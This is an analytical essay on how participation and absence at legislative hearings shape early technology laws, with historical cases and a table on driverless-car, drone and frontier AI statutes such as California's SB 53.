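In October, Sledge found that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The largest share of that went to the South Carolina Senate race, where two industry super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who used the industry's spending against her, calling her "Data Center Darline".

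A super PAC's overall win rate is a poor measure of its influence. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already a clear or likely favourite, but 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Even a perfect record against opponents is hard to interpret. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted ten candidates, most of them Republicans, in an election where Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that this makes the effect of the money hard to separate from the national swing.

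Ballots also gave residents an easy way to take part. On the same day, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local measures. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Residents who would never travel to a capitol to discuss AI training may vote on a building planned for their town, since they can see who will live next to it. But these votes are mostly about electricity, water and land, so they are weaker evidence of the safety rules residents would want for AI models.

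### Does an unopposed hearing produce a weaker law?

A law's supporters may have little reason to gather evidence if nobody disputes their claims. The lack of evidence can cause problems when the law restricts speech, because judges ask whether a less restrictive law could have achieved the same aim. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on indecent telephone messages. Supporters had told Congress that only a ban would protect children, but the Court found no evidence for this in the record.

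A fuller record later helped a law requiring cable companies to carry local broadcast channels survive in court. The Supreme Court sent a challenge to the law back to a lower court for more evidence in 1994, then upheld the requirement by 5 to 4 in 1997, relying partly on evidence that Congress and the lower court had collected. An opponent at a hearing can therefore help a law's supporters by making them prepare such evidence early.

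Most economic regulation faces a much easier test. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said that legislators' choices may rest on "rational speculation" without evidence. A thin record would matter much more for a deepfake ban than for Nevada's driverless-car law. Transparency laws could face either test. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that California probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they handled certain kinds of content. Developers could use the same argument against a duty to publish safety plans, but a judge might consider technical safety information less like an opinion than those reports.

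Many laws that drew little opposition at their hearings have lasted. No court struck down Nevada's 2011 driverless-car law, and the industry supported its 2017 revision. Illinois still has its 2019 law on AI in video interviews, which a House committee approved without hearing any witnesses. Police groups did not formally oppose Florida's 2013 drone bill, and they persuaded legislators to amend the law when they wanted more freedom.

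By contrast, many laws that opponents later attacked had already drawn objections at the hearing. Press groups testified against Texas's drone bill before photographers sued, and Colorado's AI bill also had registered opponents. A law that imposes a heavy burden gives the same groups a reason to fight it in several places, while one that imposes little may attract no opposition anywhere. Lists of lawsuits and election campaigns also leave out the laws that prompted neither. Most of the AI measures that states adopted in 2025 have not led to a prominent lawsuit, although it is too early to know how long some of them will last.

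## Do those who take part change what a law says?

A group can affect the wording of a law by giving a legislator a draft, helping sympathetic legislators with their work, asking for an exemption or threatening to oppose the bill. Supplying the draft probably gives a group the most control, because everyone who comes later has to ask for changes to its text. For example, Google brought Nevada a specific request for rules and a licence endorsement, and the ACLU of Virginia worked on its drone bill with a legislator months before the session.

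### Helping legislators who already agree

Hall and Deardorff (2006) point out in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them. This doesn't fit either of two theories political scientists have often held, that lobbyists trade campaign money for votes or that they try to change legislators' minds. The typical contribution from a political action committee was also well under $1,000, too little to buy much of anyone's time, and legislators regularly meet think tanks and public-interest groups that have no campaign money or large membership to offer.

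Their explanation is that legislators care about many issues and don't have enough staff time for all of them. A lobbyist knows one issue well and can supply research, draft speeches and amendments, and count likely votes. The legislator can then do more of what they already wanted to do.

Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time and would spend 10 of them on an AI bill. If a lobbyist hands over 10 hours of finished research, the staff can move most of those 10 hours to other work, and the office might end up with 11 hours of work on AI and 99 on everything else. But if the lobbyist adds an hour of help for every hour the staff put in, each hour of work on the AI bill takes only half an hour of staff time, and the office has a reason to do much more of it. Hall and Deardorff call this second kind of help a matching grant and think most lobbying resembles it, because a lobbyist can't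 introduce an amendment or negotiate with other members without a legislator's office.

If they are right, a group's absence also leaves its natural allies in the legislature without help. In 2011, Senator John Lee asked whether Google's technology was heading towards driverless freight. No drivers' union came to the hearings to suggest follow-up questions or an amendment, and he had little time to prepare them himself.

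Companies' preference for lobbying friendly legislators does not prove the theory, however. Foster (2021) argues in *Testing theories of lobbying* that it is hard to tell what lobbying does from whether companies lobby apparent allies or opponents. For example, a legislator may look like an ally because of past favours.

### Exemptions and threats

An exemption can end a group's opposition to a bill without changing the rest of it, as with broadcasters and deepfake bills. Requests for exemptions are also among the easiest to trace, because the group asking usually has to explain exactly what it wants.

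A threat to oppose a bill works only if legislators care about the objection. Some of the clearest evidence that they do comes from trade. American companies that import materials can ask Congress to suspend the tariff on them, and companies that make competing products can object. Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013) studied these requests between 1999 and 2006. They found that Congress was significantly less likely to grant a suspension when more competing companies objected, even after accounting for lobbying spending. But companies can easily tell when a tariff bill would hurt them, so these bills are a poor guide to bills on new technologies.

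### Does money decide who wins?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) is one of the largest studies of which side wins policy disputes in Washington. The researchers asked a random sample of lobbyists what they had worked on most recently, which gave them 98 federal issues from 1999 to 2002, many of them obscure. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, grouped 2,221 participants into 214 sides, and followed each issue for about four years.

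*Lobbying and Policy Change* found that lobbying spending, campaign contributions, membership and other resources barely predicted whether participants got what they wanted. None of the correlations reached 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The side with more of a given resource won between 45% and 56% of the time, which is close to chance. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns. Allies such as committee chairs and senior agency officials were more useful than resources. Of all the campaigns, 60% failed to change policy.

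Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page seemed to reach a different conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 poll questions about proposed federal policies, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each proposal within four years. The estimated chance of adoption was 16% when powerful interest groups were strongly opposed and 47% when they were strongly in favour. The views of average citizens had almost no separate effect once the researchers accounted for those of interest groups and affluent people.

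Gilens and Page measured the balance of positions among a few dozen powerful groups, which is one-sided only when most of those groups agree, whereas Baumgartner and colleagues measured resources and found that well-funded groups often oppose each other. Organisations from *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies took part in 52 of the 98 issues and were on opposing sides in 17 of them. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) reconciles the findings in a similar way. It argues that the positions of the most entrenched groups matter, but that the two sides' total spending tends to cancel out.

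Existing policy also hides some of the effect of money. A rich industry may have won favourable rules decades ago and now spend heavily to keep them, but a study of recent changes would record only whether it won the latest dispute. Results also depend on whether a study counts all groups equally or gives more weight to those that spend more. *Polarized Pluralism* (Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz, 2020) estimated the political leanings of more than 2,600 groups and found little conservative skew until it weighted them by their spending on lobbying and campaigns.

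These findings concern Congress, where most large disputes attract money on both sides. At the first hearing on a new technology, one side may have a paid lobbyist and the other nobody. A study that finds little effect from having more money than an opponent can't show that having no opponent makes no difference.

### Is it better to have many allies or varied ones?

*Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz 2017) examined 4,757 bills in Congress between 2005 and 2014. Committees consider only a small share of the bills they receive, and Lorenz argued that their chairs look for signs that a bill can win wide support. The study counted different kinds of interest, so three drug companies count as one, while an insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group count as three.

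Committees were more likely to consider bills whose supporters represented more kinds of interest than their opponents did. The estimated probability of consideration was 9.3% higher when this advantage was fairly large (one standard deviation above average) than when it was fairly small (one below). Campaign contributions from the industries and causes involved had no statistically significant effect. Adding another organisation of a kind already present slightly lowered a bill's chances.

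Agencies may respond similarly when they fill in the details of a law. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined comments that organisations signed jointly on nearly 350 proposed federal rules, and found that agencies favoured recommendations from varied coalitions over those from business-dominated ones. The sponsors of California's SB 53 therefore had a practical reason to welcome unions and parents' groups alongside AI safety groups, though nobody has shown that these allies changed the bill's text.

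### Why blocking is easier than passing

A California bill normally has to clear seven stages: two committees and a floor vote in each house, and then the governor. If it has an 80% chance of clearing each stage, it has about a 21% chance of becoming law. An opponent who halves the chance at one stage cuts the overall chance to about 10%. A supporter who makes one stage certain raises it to only about 26%.

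Baumgartner and colleagues studied 98 federal policy issues. On 12 of them, the side seeking change had far more resources than the side defending existing policy, but policy changed on only five. On another seven, the defenders had far more resources, and policy changed on one. Butler and Miller's research on three state legislatures links intensive lobbying to policies staying as they are.

A bill can also fail without any opponents. In 2000, nearly 100 groups supported repealing a 3% federal tax on phone bills, and only two House members voted against repeal. But the Senate had other priorities, the session ended, and the budget surplus that made repeal affordable disappeared. Seventeen of the 98 issues had only one side, and the lack of opposition was a good predictor of failure. Many of these proposals had little chance of passing, so nobody needed to fight them. Nevada's AB 511 was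 unusual because it had no organised opponents and still became law within months.

### What an empty room may conceal

Groups choose which bills to work on, so comparing opposed bills with unopposed ones can give the wrong answer about the effect of opposition. Suppose a trade association follows 110 bills. It ignores 100 that each have a 5% chance of passing and opposes the other ten, which cuts their chances from 60% to 45%. A researcher who compared the two sets would find that the opposed bills passed nine times as often. Opposition would seem to help bills pass, even though it lowered the chances of these ten by 15 percentage points.

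Lorenz's data have a related problem because they come from MapLight, a nonprofit that recorded groups' positions mainly on bills that had moved forward or made the news. Committees approved 21% of the bills in the sample, compared with 7% of all bills. Lorenz argues that this selection probably makes the estimated effects too small. But groups may join a coalition because the bill already looks likely to succeed, which would make the effect of diversity look too large.

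The largest collection of interest groups' positions on federal bills has the same difficulty with cause and effect. For *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a language model to read lobbying reports from 2009 to 2022. When the reports were unclear, a second model inferred positions from the connections between groups, lobbyists, legislators and bills. Together, the models produced 279,104 positions by 12,032 groups on 42,475 bills. The language model agreed with people on 97% of 391 clear test cases. In testing, the second model was right about 79% of the time, so the researchers kept only the predictions it rated as at least 90% likely.

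On bills that became law, recorded support rose sharply around enactment. On bills the president vetoed, opposition and requests for amendments rose after the bills had passed a floor vote. Late opposition might have helped cause some vetoes, but opponents may also have joined because the bills had passed that vote. The second model also used each bill's final outcome to infer positions, so testing whether those positions predict outcomes would be partly circular. The researchers avoided this in their analysis of timing by using only the positions the language model had extracted from the reports.

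Sponsors can also weaken a bill before anyone speaks against it. *Pivots or Partisans?* (Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz, 2023) estimated where 1,007 congressional bills fell on a political scale. The most effective legislators tended to propose bills closer to the centre than their own views, giving up some of what they wanted for a better chance of passing the rest.

Senator Scott Wiener seems to have anticipated opponents' objections when he wrote SB 53. After the governor vetoed his previous bill, SB 1047, Wiener left out its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, so companies didn't need to write letters against it. Anyone who read only the SB 53 letters would miss that opponents had already defeated the ban, with the governor's help, which was one of their largest successes.

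### Which comparisons help?

Experiments avoid the selection problem by randomly choosing who is lobbied. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four such experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no effect. This is a reason not to assume that expert advice changes what legislators do. But researchers can't easily randomize who writes the first draft or who meets privately with the governor.

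For a single law, comparing successive versions is often the best way to tell whether those who took part changed it. If a group asks for specific words and they appear in the next version, its request is a likely cause, especially if the wording is unusual. The comparison must also include requests that failed, because almost any amendment will please somebody. For example, business groups got many of the definitions they wanted in SB 53 but failed to get thresholds based on company size removed. The press failed to get an exemption from Texas's drone law.

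Similar bills in different states can show what happens when the participants change. Carmakers got protection from lawsuits over converted vehicles in Florida and Nevada but not in California, where their public objections were not enough to secure it. The states also differ in their courts, politics and industries, so the comparison can't show how much the carmakers' lobbying mattered in Florida and Nevada.

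### Tracing clauses to participants

The table applies these tests to one clause of each kind in the driverless-car, drone and frontier AI laws, or to a failed proposal where that is more informative. "Documented" means a participant is on record as asking for or proposing the provision, objecting to the text it replaced, or prompting the change. "Plausible" means a participant had a matching interest or made a related request. "Unknown" means the record does not show who was responsible. Even a documented link doesn't prove that legislators would have acted differently without the request.

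| Provision | Driverless cars | Drones | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Michigan lets technology companies as well as carmakers run fleets. Documented: technology companies | Virginia's moratorium covered regulatory inspectors as well as police. Plausible: farm groups | California's main duties start at $500 million in revenue. Documented for the earlier $100 million threshold: Anthropic. Unknown for the increase |
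| Exemptions | Nevada's texting ban exempts people in driverless cars. Documented: Google | Texas exempts electricity and gas utilities' work. Documented: the utility industry | California excludes risks from publicly available information. Documented: the Chamber of Commerce's coalition |
| Outside verification | Nevada replaced some state standards with self-certification. Plausible: Waymo and General Motors | Florida police can use drones with a judge's warrant or in emergencies. Plausible: police chiefs | California dropped independent audits. Unknown |
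| Incident reports | California's governor vetoed wider reporting, which the Teamsters had backed. Unknown who persuaded him, if anyone | Texas requires larger police agencies to report on their flights. Unknown | California requires reports within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Documented: the Assembly privacy committee |
| Penalties | Nevada punishes companies that lie when certifying a vehicle. Unknown | Texas replaced damages of up to $50,000 with penalties of $5,000 or $10,000. Plausible: Texans for Lawsuit Reform | California cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Unknown |
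| Liability | Florida protects carmakers when another company converts a vehicle. Plausible: carmakers | Texas allows actual damages only if someone distributes images with malice. Plausible: Texans for Lawsuit Reform | California exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Plausible: the Chamber of Commerce's coalition |
| Preemption | A California bill to require local approval failed. Unknown who stopped it | Florida and Texas limit cities' drone rules. Plausible: drone companies | California bars local rules on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk. Unknown |

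All the documented changes linked to outside groups concern whom or what a law covers. A company that wants legislators to leave it out has to describe itself and propose wording, often in testimony or a letter. Rules on audits and penalties are more likely to change late, in meetings that leave no public record, as probably happened with SB 53. The records therefore show more clearly who escaped a duty than who weakened it for everyone.

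The direction of the changes gives some further evidence. Most of the documented changes that groups requested narrowed a law or opened a market to the group that asked. The 24-hour reporting rule made the law stricter, but it came from a legislative committee, whose members and staff could add duties that no company had requested. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that government allies matter more than money. About 40% of the participants in their study were government officials, so it is often hard to tell lobbyists from the people they lobby.

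Tracing individual clauses also understates the influence of a bill's sponsors, because their main achievement may be that the bill exists at all. The sponsors of SB 53 lost the requirement for independent audits and most of the maximum penalty, but the duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents became law despite continued opposition.

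## Are first laws corrected once the missing groups arrive?

A group that missed the hearing on a first law can later ask legislators to change it. By then, companies may have spent money to comply, an agency may have hired staff to enforce the law, and customers may depend on what it allows. All of them have a reason to defend the law. Political scientists call this policy feedback, meaning that a policy changes later politics.

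Schattschneider described the process in a 1935 book on American tariffs and summed it up as "new policies create a new politics". Industries protected by a tariff grew and could afford more lobbying. Businesses that the tariff hurt either adapted, ran out of money to fight it, or closed.

### How a law builds its own defenders

The political scientist Paul Pierson developed this idea in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). In a process with increasing returns, each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more attractive. Pierson took four causes of this from the economist Brian Arthur, and all four could apply to a law that lets companies certify their own vehicles. Setting up a certification system is expensive, so companies don't want to do it twice. Engineers and officials get better at using it. Insurers and suppliers fit their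 contracts to it. Companies that expect the rule to last make plans that depend on it.

To show why early events matter, Pierson described an urn with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the expected long-run share of red balls rises from 50% to 67%. A red ball on the hundredth draw would raise the expected share by less than one percentage point.

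In a market, competitors and falling profits can expose a bad choice. Pierson argued that politics corrects mistakes less reliably, because people often can't tell whether a law is working, politicians rarely plan far beyond the next election, and legislative rules make existing laws hard to change.

A permissive law can create the companies that later defend it. Google was the only company asking Nevada for a driverless-car law in 2011, but by 2025 an organised industry was there to oppose a stricter law. A strict ban can last because the companies that would lobby for its repeal never form.

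### Reforms that did not last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik followed several major federal reforms after Congress passed them and found that many did not last. In 1986, Congress removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, then made thousands of changes to the tax code over the next two decades and restored much of the old complexity. In 1996, it replaced farm subsidies tied to crop prices with fixed payments that were supposed to shrink. When prices fell two years later, it voted for emergency payments, and in 2002 it brought back subsidies tied to prices.

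The quickest reversal was of a law Congress passed in 1988. It gave older Americans more protection against large medical bills and charged the better-off among them a surtax to help pay for it. AARP, the largest organisation of older people, supported the law but had misjudged its members. Many of them were furious about the surtax, and Congress repealed most of the law 17 months after the president signed it.

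Congress let airlines choose their own routes and fares in 1978, and the reform survived. Airlines reorganised their networks around hub airports, and new airlines entered the market. The agency that had controlled routes closed at the start of 1985, so restoring the old system would have meant rebuilding it. Patashnik argued that reforms last when they break up the old alliances and lead people to make investments that depend on the new rules.

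This makes Pierson's argument more precise. For a law to gain defenders, the people who benefit from it have to build something on it before the people it burdens can organise; the passage of time alone is not enough. Colorado's 2024 AI law never reached that point because legislators replaced it before it took effect.

### American nuclear power

The few people who made the first decisions about civilian nuclear power nearly all wanted it to succeed. A 1954 law allowed private companies to own reactors and required the Atomic Energy Commission to both promote and regulate the industry. A single joint committee handled nuclear power in Congress. In 1957, the Price-Anderson Act capped liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million, which removed one of the industry's main worries.

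Baumgartner and Jones call this kind of arrangement a policy monopoly. A closed group makes the decisions, and the policy's favorable public image (in this case, cheap power from peaceful atoms) discourages outsiders from interfering. Baumgartner and Jones argue that critics can still break the monopoly by venue shopping, which means taking the issue to institutions more receptive to their views.

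They measured attention partly by counting articles listed in the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of popular magazines, and partly by counting congressional hearings (Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson describe both sources in *Studying Policy Dynamics*). They measured tone by judging whether an industry leader would have been pleased or unhappy to see each article's title. In the mid-1950s, the titles were mostly favourable. They became more critical during the 1960s, and by about the end of that decade unfavourable titles outnumbered favourable ones. Attention peaked much later, around the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979.

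Unions had already gone to court over a reactor near Detroit in the 1950s, but the Supreme Court sided with the commission in 1961. Critics did better once they had more places to challenge the commission. A new environmental law took effect in 1970, and the next year a federal appeals court ruled that the commission was not following it when it licensed reactors. Scientists challenged the commission's assumptions about emergency cooling at long public hearings. More congressional committees began to examine the industry. Congress voted in 1974 to split up the commission, separating regulation from promotion, and it abolished the joint committee in 1977. In 1976, California stopped approving new reactors until the federal government had a way to dispose of their waste.

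American utilities ordered no new reactors for about 30 years after 1978, but critics were not the only reason. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and many projects ran far over budget. Tighter safety rules added to the costs, so it is hard to separate the critics' influence from the economics. *Nuclear Energy* (2006) tested Baumgartner and Jones's theory on Britain's nuclear industry and found support for parts of it, but also weaknesses.

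The correction also came late for anyone who had wanted a say in the original decisions. By then, companies had built or started building dozens of reactors, and the law still limits liability for accidents.

States later reversed some of their restrictions with little debate. Wisconsin repealed its ban on new nuclear plants in 2016. *No conflict, no coverage* (2018) examines how the repeal passed without news coverage of any opposition, and describes a coordinated effort by politicians and the industry to present it favourably. A revision can therefore attract as little debate as a first law, even on a subject that newspapers once covered heavily.

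### The man with the red flag

Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, better known as the Red Flag Act, required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle with a red flag. It is a common example of an early restriction that held back a technology. The debates in Parliament suggest that the vehicles' own users asked for the new law as part of a bargain. This is more complicated than popular accounts, which often blame railway companies and the horse-drawn carriage trade.

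An 1861 Act allowed steam engines to travel at up to ten miles an hour on country roads. It also let the government ban them from an area's roads by day if they were dangerous or inconvenient. Residents who feared for their horses applied for these bans from 1862. The researcher John Agnew found that the bans increasingly hindered farm work, because a steam plough could not travel by road between fields in daylight. At Eastry in Kent, a minority of local people obtained a ban.

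The 1865 bill was meant to remedy the effects of the bans. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Earl of Hardwicke told the House of Lords that they had "almost entirely put a stop to" a valuable kind of transport. The bill would end the government's power to impose bans. In return, engines would have to slow to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and have three attendants instead of two. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two engines and had farms five miles apart, supported a change in the law. The Earl of Carnarvon objected that the bill removed valuable safeguards.

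Hansard records that the House of Commons had already voted 73 to 35 against making the third attendant walk 100 yards ahead instead of 60. Members also voted 90 to 32 to change the 60 yards from a minimum to a maximum. The final Act made it a minimum again and required the attendant to carry a red flag. Hardwicke had not mentioned a flag when he described the bill, so the Lords probably added it in committee. Hansard also reports Kinnaird's complaint that the way the Lords chose that committee suggested a plan to defeat the bill.

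Engine users got only part of what they wanted. Agnew found that local authorities in Cambridge, Dover, London and other places soon imposed new limits on travelling hours.

Critics attacked the flag requirement within a few years. In 1871, according to Hansard, the Earl of Dunmore called the man carrying the flag "a positive nuisance" who frightened horses that might otherwise have passed quietly. Hansard also records a member of the Commons saying in 1877 that the law's requirements often forced engine owners to break it. Parliament dropped the flag from the national rules in 1878, but kept the low speed limits and still required someone to walk 20 yards ahead. Some counties continued to require a flag.

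By the 1890s, French and German manufacturers were selling light motor cars. British courts applied the locomotive rules to these cars, and even to a motorised tricycle. According to Hansard, Lord Harris told the Lords in 1896 that supporters of the new vehicles had put pressure on two successive governments. These supporters included Harry Lawson, who had bought the British rights to Daimler's engine patents, and Sir David Salomons, who ran an association to promote motor vehicles. No car manufacturer could have objected to the rules in 1865, just as almost no film company could have helped write America's 1909 Copyright Act.

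Other interests were present in 1896. County councils, which paid for roads, worried when the bill's weight limit rose from two tons to four. The final limit was three tons, according to vLex's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*. A cab driver's objection also reached the Commons. Hansard records one member saying that he had overheard his driver asking a policeman not to let him "vote for those blessed autos".

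The 1896 Act exempted light vehicles from the old rules and left heavy engines under them. Parliament corrected the law for the newly organised group, as legislators did when they added exemptions to Texas's drone law. Some critics say the delay made Britain lose its lead in making cars, but the rules can have held back practical petrol cars for about a decade at most, because Carl Benz built the first one only in 1885.

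### Copies of an untested law

Correcting a first law in Britain meant persuading one Parliament, but in the United States a mistake in a first law can spread to many states before anyone has measured its effects. *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, compared nearly a million state bills with model bills, which are texts that outside groups write for legislators to introduce. Over eight years, legislators introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from models, and more than 2,100 of them became law.

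Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in 2014 that state legislators with less experience and fewer staff relied more on business-backed model bills. This fits Hall and Deardorff's view of lobbying as help for busy legislators. It also suggests that the legislators who copy these bills are mostly those least able to check them.

Self-defence law shows how quickly one state's law can spread to others. In 2005, Florida ended the duty to retreat before using deadly force in a public place. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings together conservative legislators and companies, soon turned the law into a model bill. More than a dozen states passed similar laws in 2006. Cheng and Hoekstra estimated in 2013 that laws of this kind had increased homicides by about 8%. Nobody could have made that estimate from Florida's first few months under the law. By the time the study came out, critics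 had to seek repeal in more than 20 states.

Driverless-car laws spread similarly. Nevada's 2017 bill used language close to that of bills in several other states. New York's 2026 amendments also brought its frontier AI law closer to California's. Copying can make a law harder to correct even when every state agrees that it needs changes, because companies that operate nationally will resist a change that makes one state's law different from the others.

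A shared text can also alert opponents. Companies that fought Colorado's AI law were ready for the related Virginia bill, which the governor vetoed. A shared text is most likely to escape attention when the first version places very little burden on organised groups.

### What happens when laws expire?

Legislators who doubt their own judgement can give a law an expiry date, often called a sunset clause. Supporters must then pass a new bill to keep the law. This should favour critics, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one.

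In practice, temporary laws like the Red Flag Act are often easy to renew. In 1871, Earl Grey hoped the Lords would refuse to renew the Act, but Parliament kept it going, eventually as one item in an annual bill that extended many expiring laws at once. Legislators in the new Irish Free State continued it again in 1922 (Irish Statute Book, *Expiring Laws Continuance Act, 1922*) and made it permanent two years later (Irish Statute Book, *Expiring Laws Act, 1924*).

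A British parliamentary committee examined these annual bills in 1922. Members of Parliament could propose dropping a law from the list but could not amend it, and the government introduced the bill too late each year for much debate. The committee concluded that Parliament was continuing experimental laws "without either suitable amendment or adequate discussion" (Hansard 1922). One member complained that Parliament had renewed an Act to protect sand grouse every year, although hunters had shot all the sand grouse before it passed. The government proposed to make that Act permanent, along with the 1903 Motor Car Act, which its own transport ministry wanted to replace.

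American expiry dates have had mixed results. The laws in this table are well-known examples, so they can't show how often sunset clauses work.

| Federal law | First expiry date | What happened |
|---|---:|---|
| Price-Anderson Act (1957), limiting liability for nuclear accidents | 1967 | Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until the end of 2065 |
| Assault weapons ban (1994) | 2004 | Congress let it lapse |
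| Internet Tax Freedom Act (1998), barring new state taxes on internet access | 2001 | Congress renewed it several times and made it permanent in 2016 |
| Surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act (2001) | 2005 | Congress made most of them permanent in 2006, and the last three lapsed in 2020 |
| Limits on federal safety rules for space passengers (2004) | 2012 | Congress has extended them several times, currently until 2028 |

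Three of these laws protected an industry from liability, taxes or regulation, and all three lasted many years past their first expiry date. The industries had grown used to the protection and had lobbyists to defend it, as Pierson's account would predict. The weapons ban restricted an industry, and its opponents only had to prevent a renewal vote for it to lapse. An expiry date can therefore favour the better-organised side whether the law is permissive or restrictive. The draft federal AI bill of June 2026 would block state laws on AI development for three years, but that term could be extended, as the internet tax ban's first three-year term was.

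A sunset clause helped critics of the surveillance powers. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of the powers to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. That power was due to expire in June 2015, so its supporters needed Congress to renew it, and Congress ended the bulk collection when it did.

States have also tried sunset clauses on a large scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, which set dates for certain agencies to close unless legislators renewed them. About three dozen states had similar laws by the early 1980s. Roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and led to few important agencies closing.

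### Reviews, agency rules and moving thresholds

A review clause keeps a law in force but requires someone to examine it on a schedule. The federal Clean Air Act, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality standards every five years. The agency has often missed the deadline. In the 1990s, the American Lung Association sued over an overdue review of the standards for soot and dust. A court set a timetable, and the agency tightened the standards in 1997. The deadline was useful because an organised group could sue to enforce it, and reviews are easier to postpone when nobody outside government can enforce them.

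Legislators can also let an agency adjust the rules. In the 1896 debate on motor cars, the former minister Anthony Mundella asked Parliament to keep the rules "elastic" so that officials could adapt them as the invention developed. The final Act allowed up to 14 miles an hour but let the Local Government Board set a lower limit, and the board chose 12. Agencies can act faster than legislatures, but they can respond to whoever reaches them first. Officials used this kind of power to impose the daytime bans of the 1860s on behalf of residents who knew how to apply.

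Thresholds based on money or technology need particular attention because they can go out of date even when the wording doesn't change. In 1976, Congress required companies to notify the government of large mergers, using a threshold of $15 million. Inflation brought more and more small deals under the rule, but Congress did not raise the threshold until 2000, when it also arranged for yearly adjustments. A cost threshold for AI can instead cover too little as training gets cheaper. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security projected that the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. SB 1047's $100 million threshold would therefore gradually have excluded equally powerful models.

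California's SB 53 dropped the training-cost test but still writes its computing and revenue thresholds into the statute. Its main duties have no expiry date. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year "whether and how to update" the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. Large developers must also review their own safety plans at least once a year. New York's amended law creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers and publish annual reports.

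California's department can only advise. If it finds a threshold out of date, changing it will take a new bill, and the companies that bill would newly cover can oppose it.
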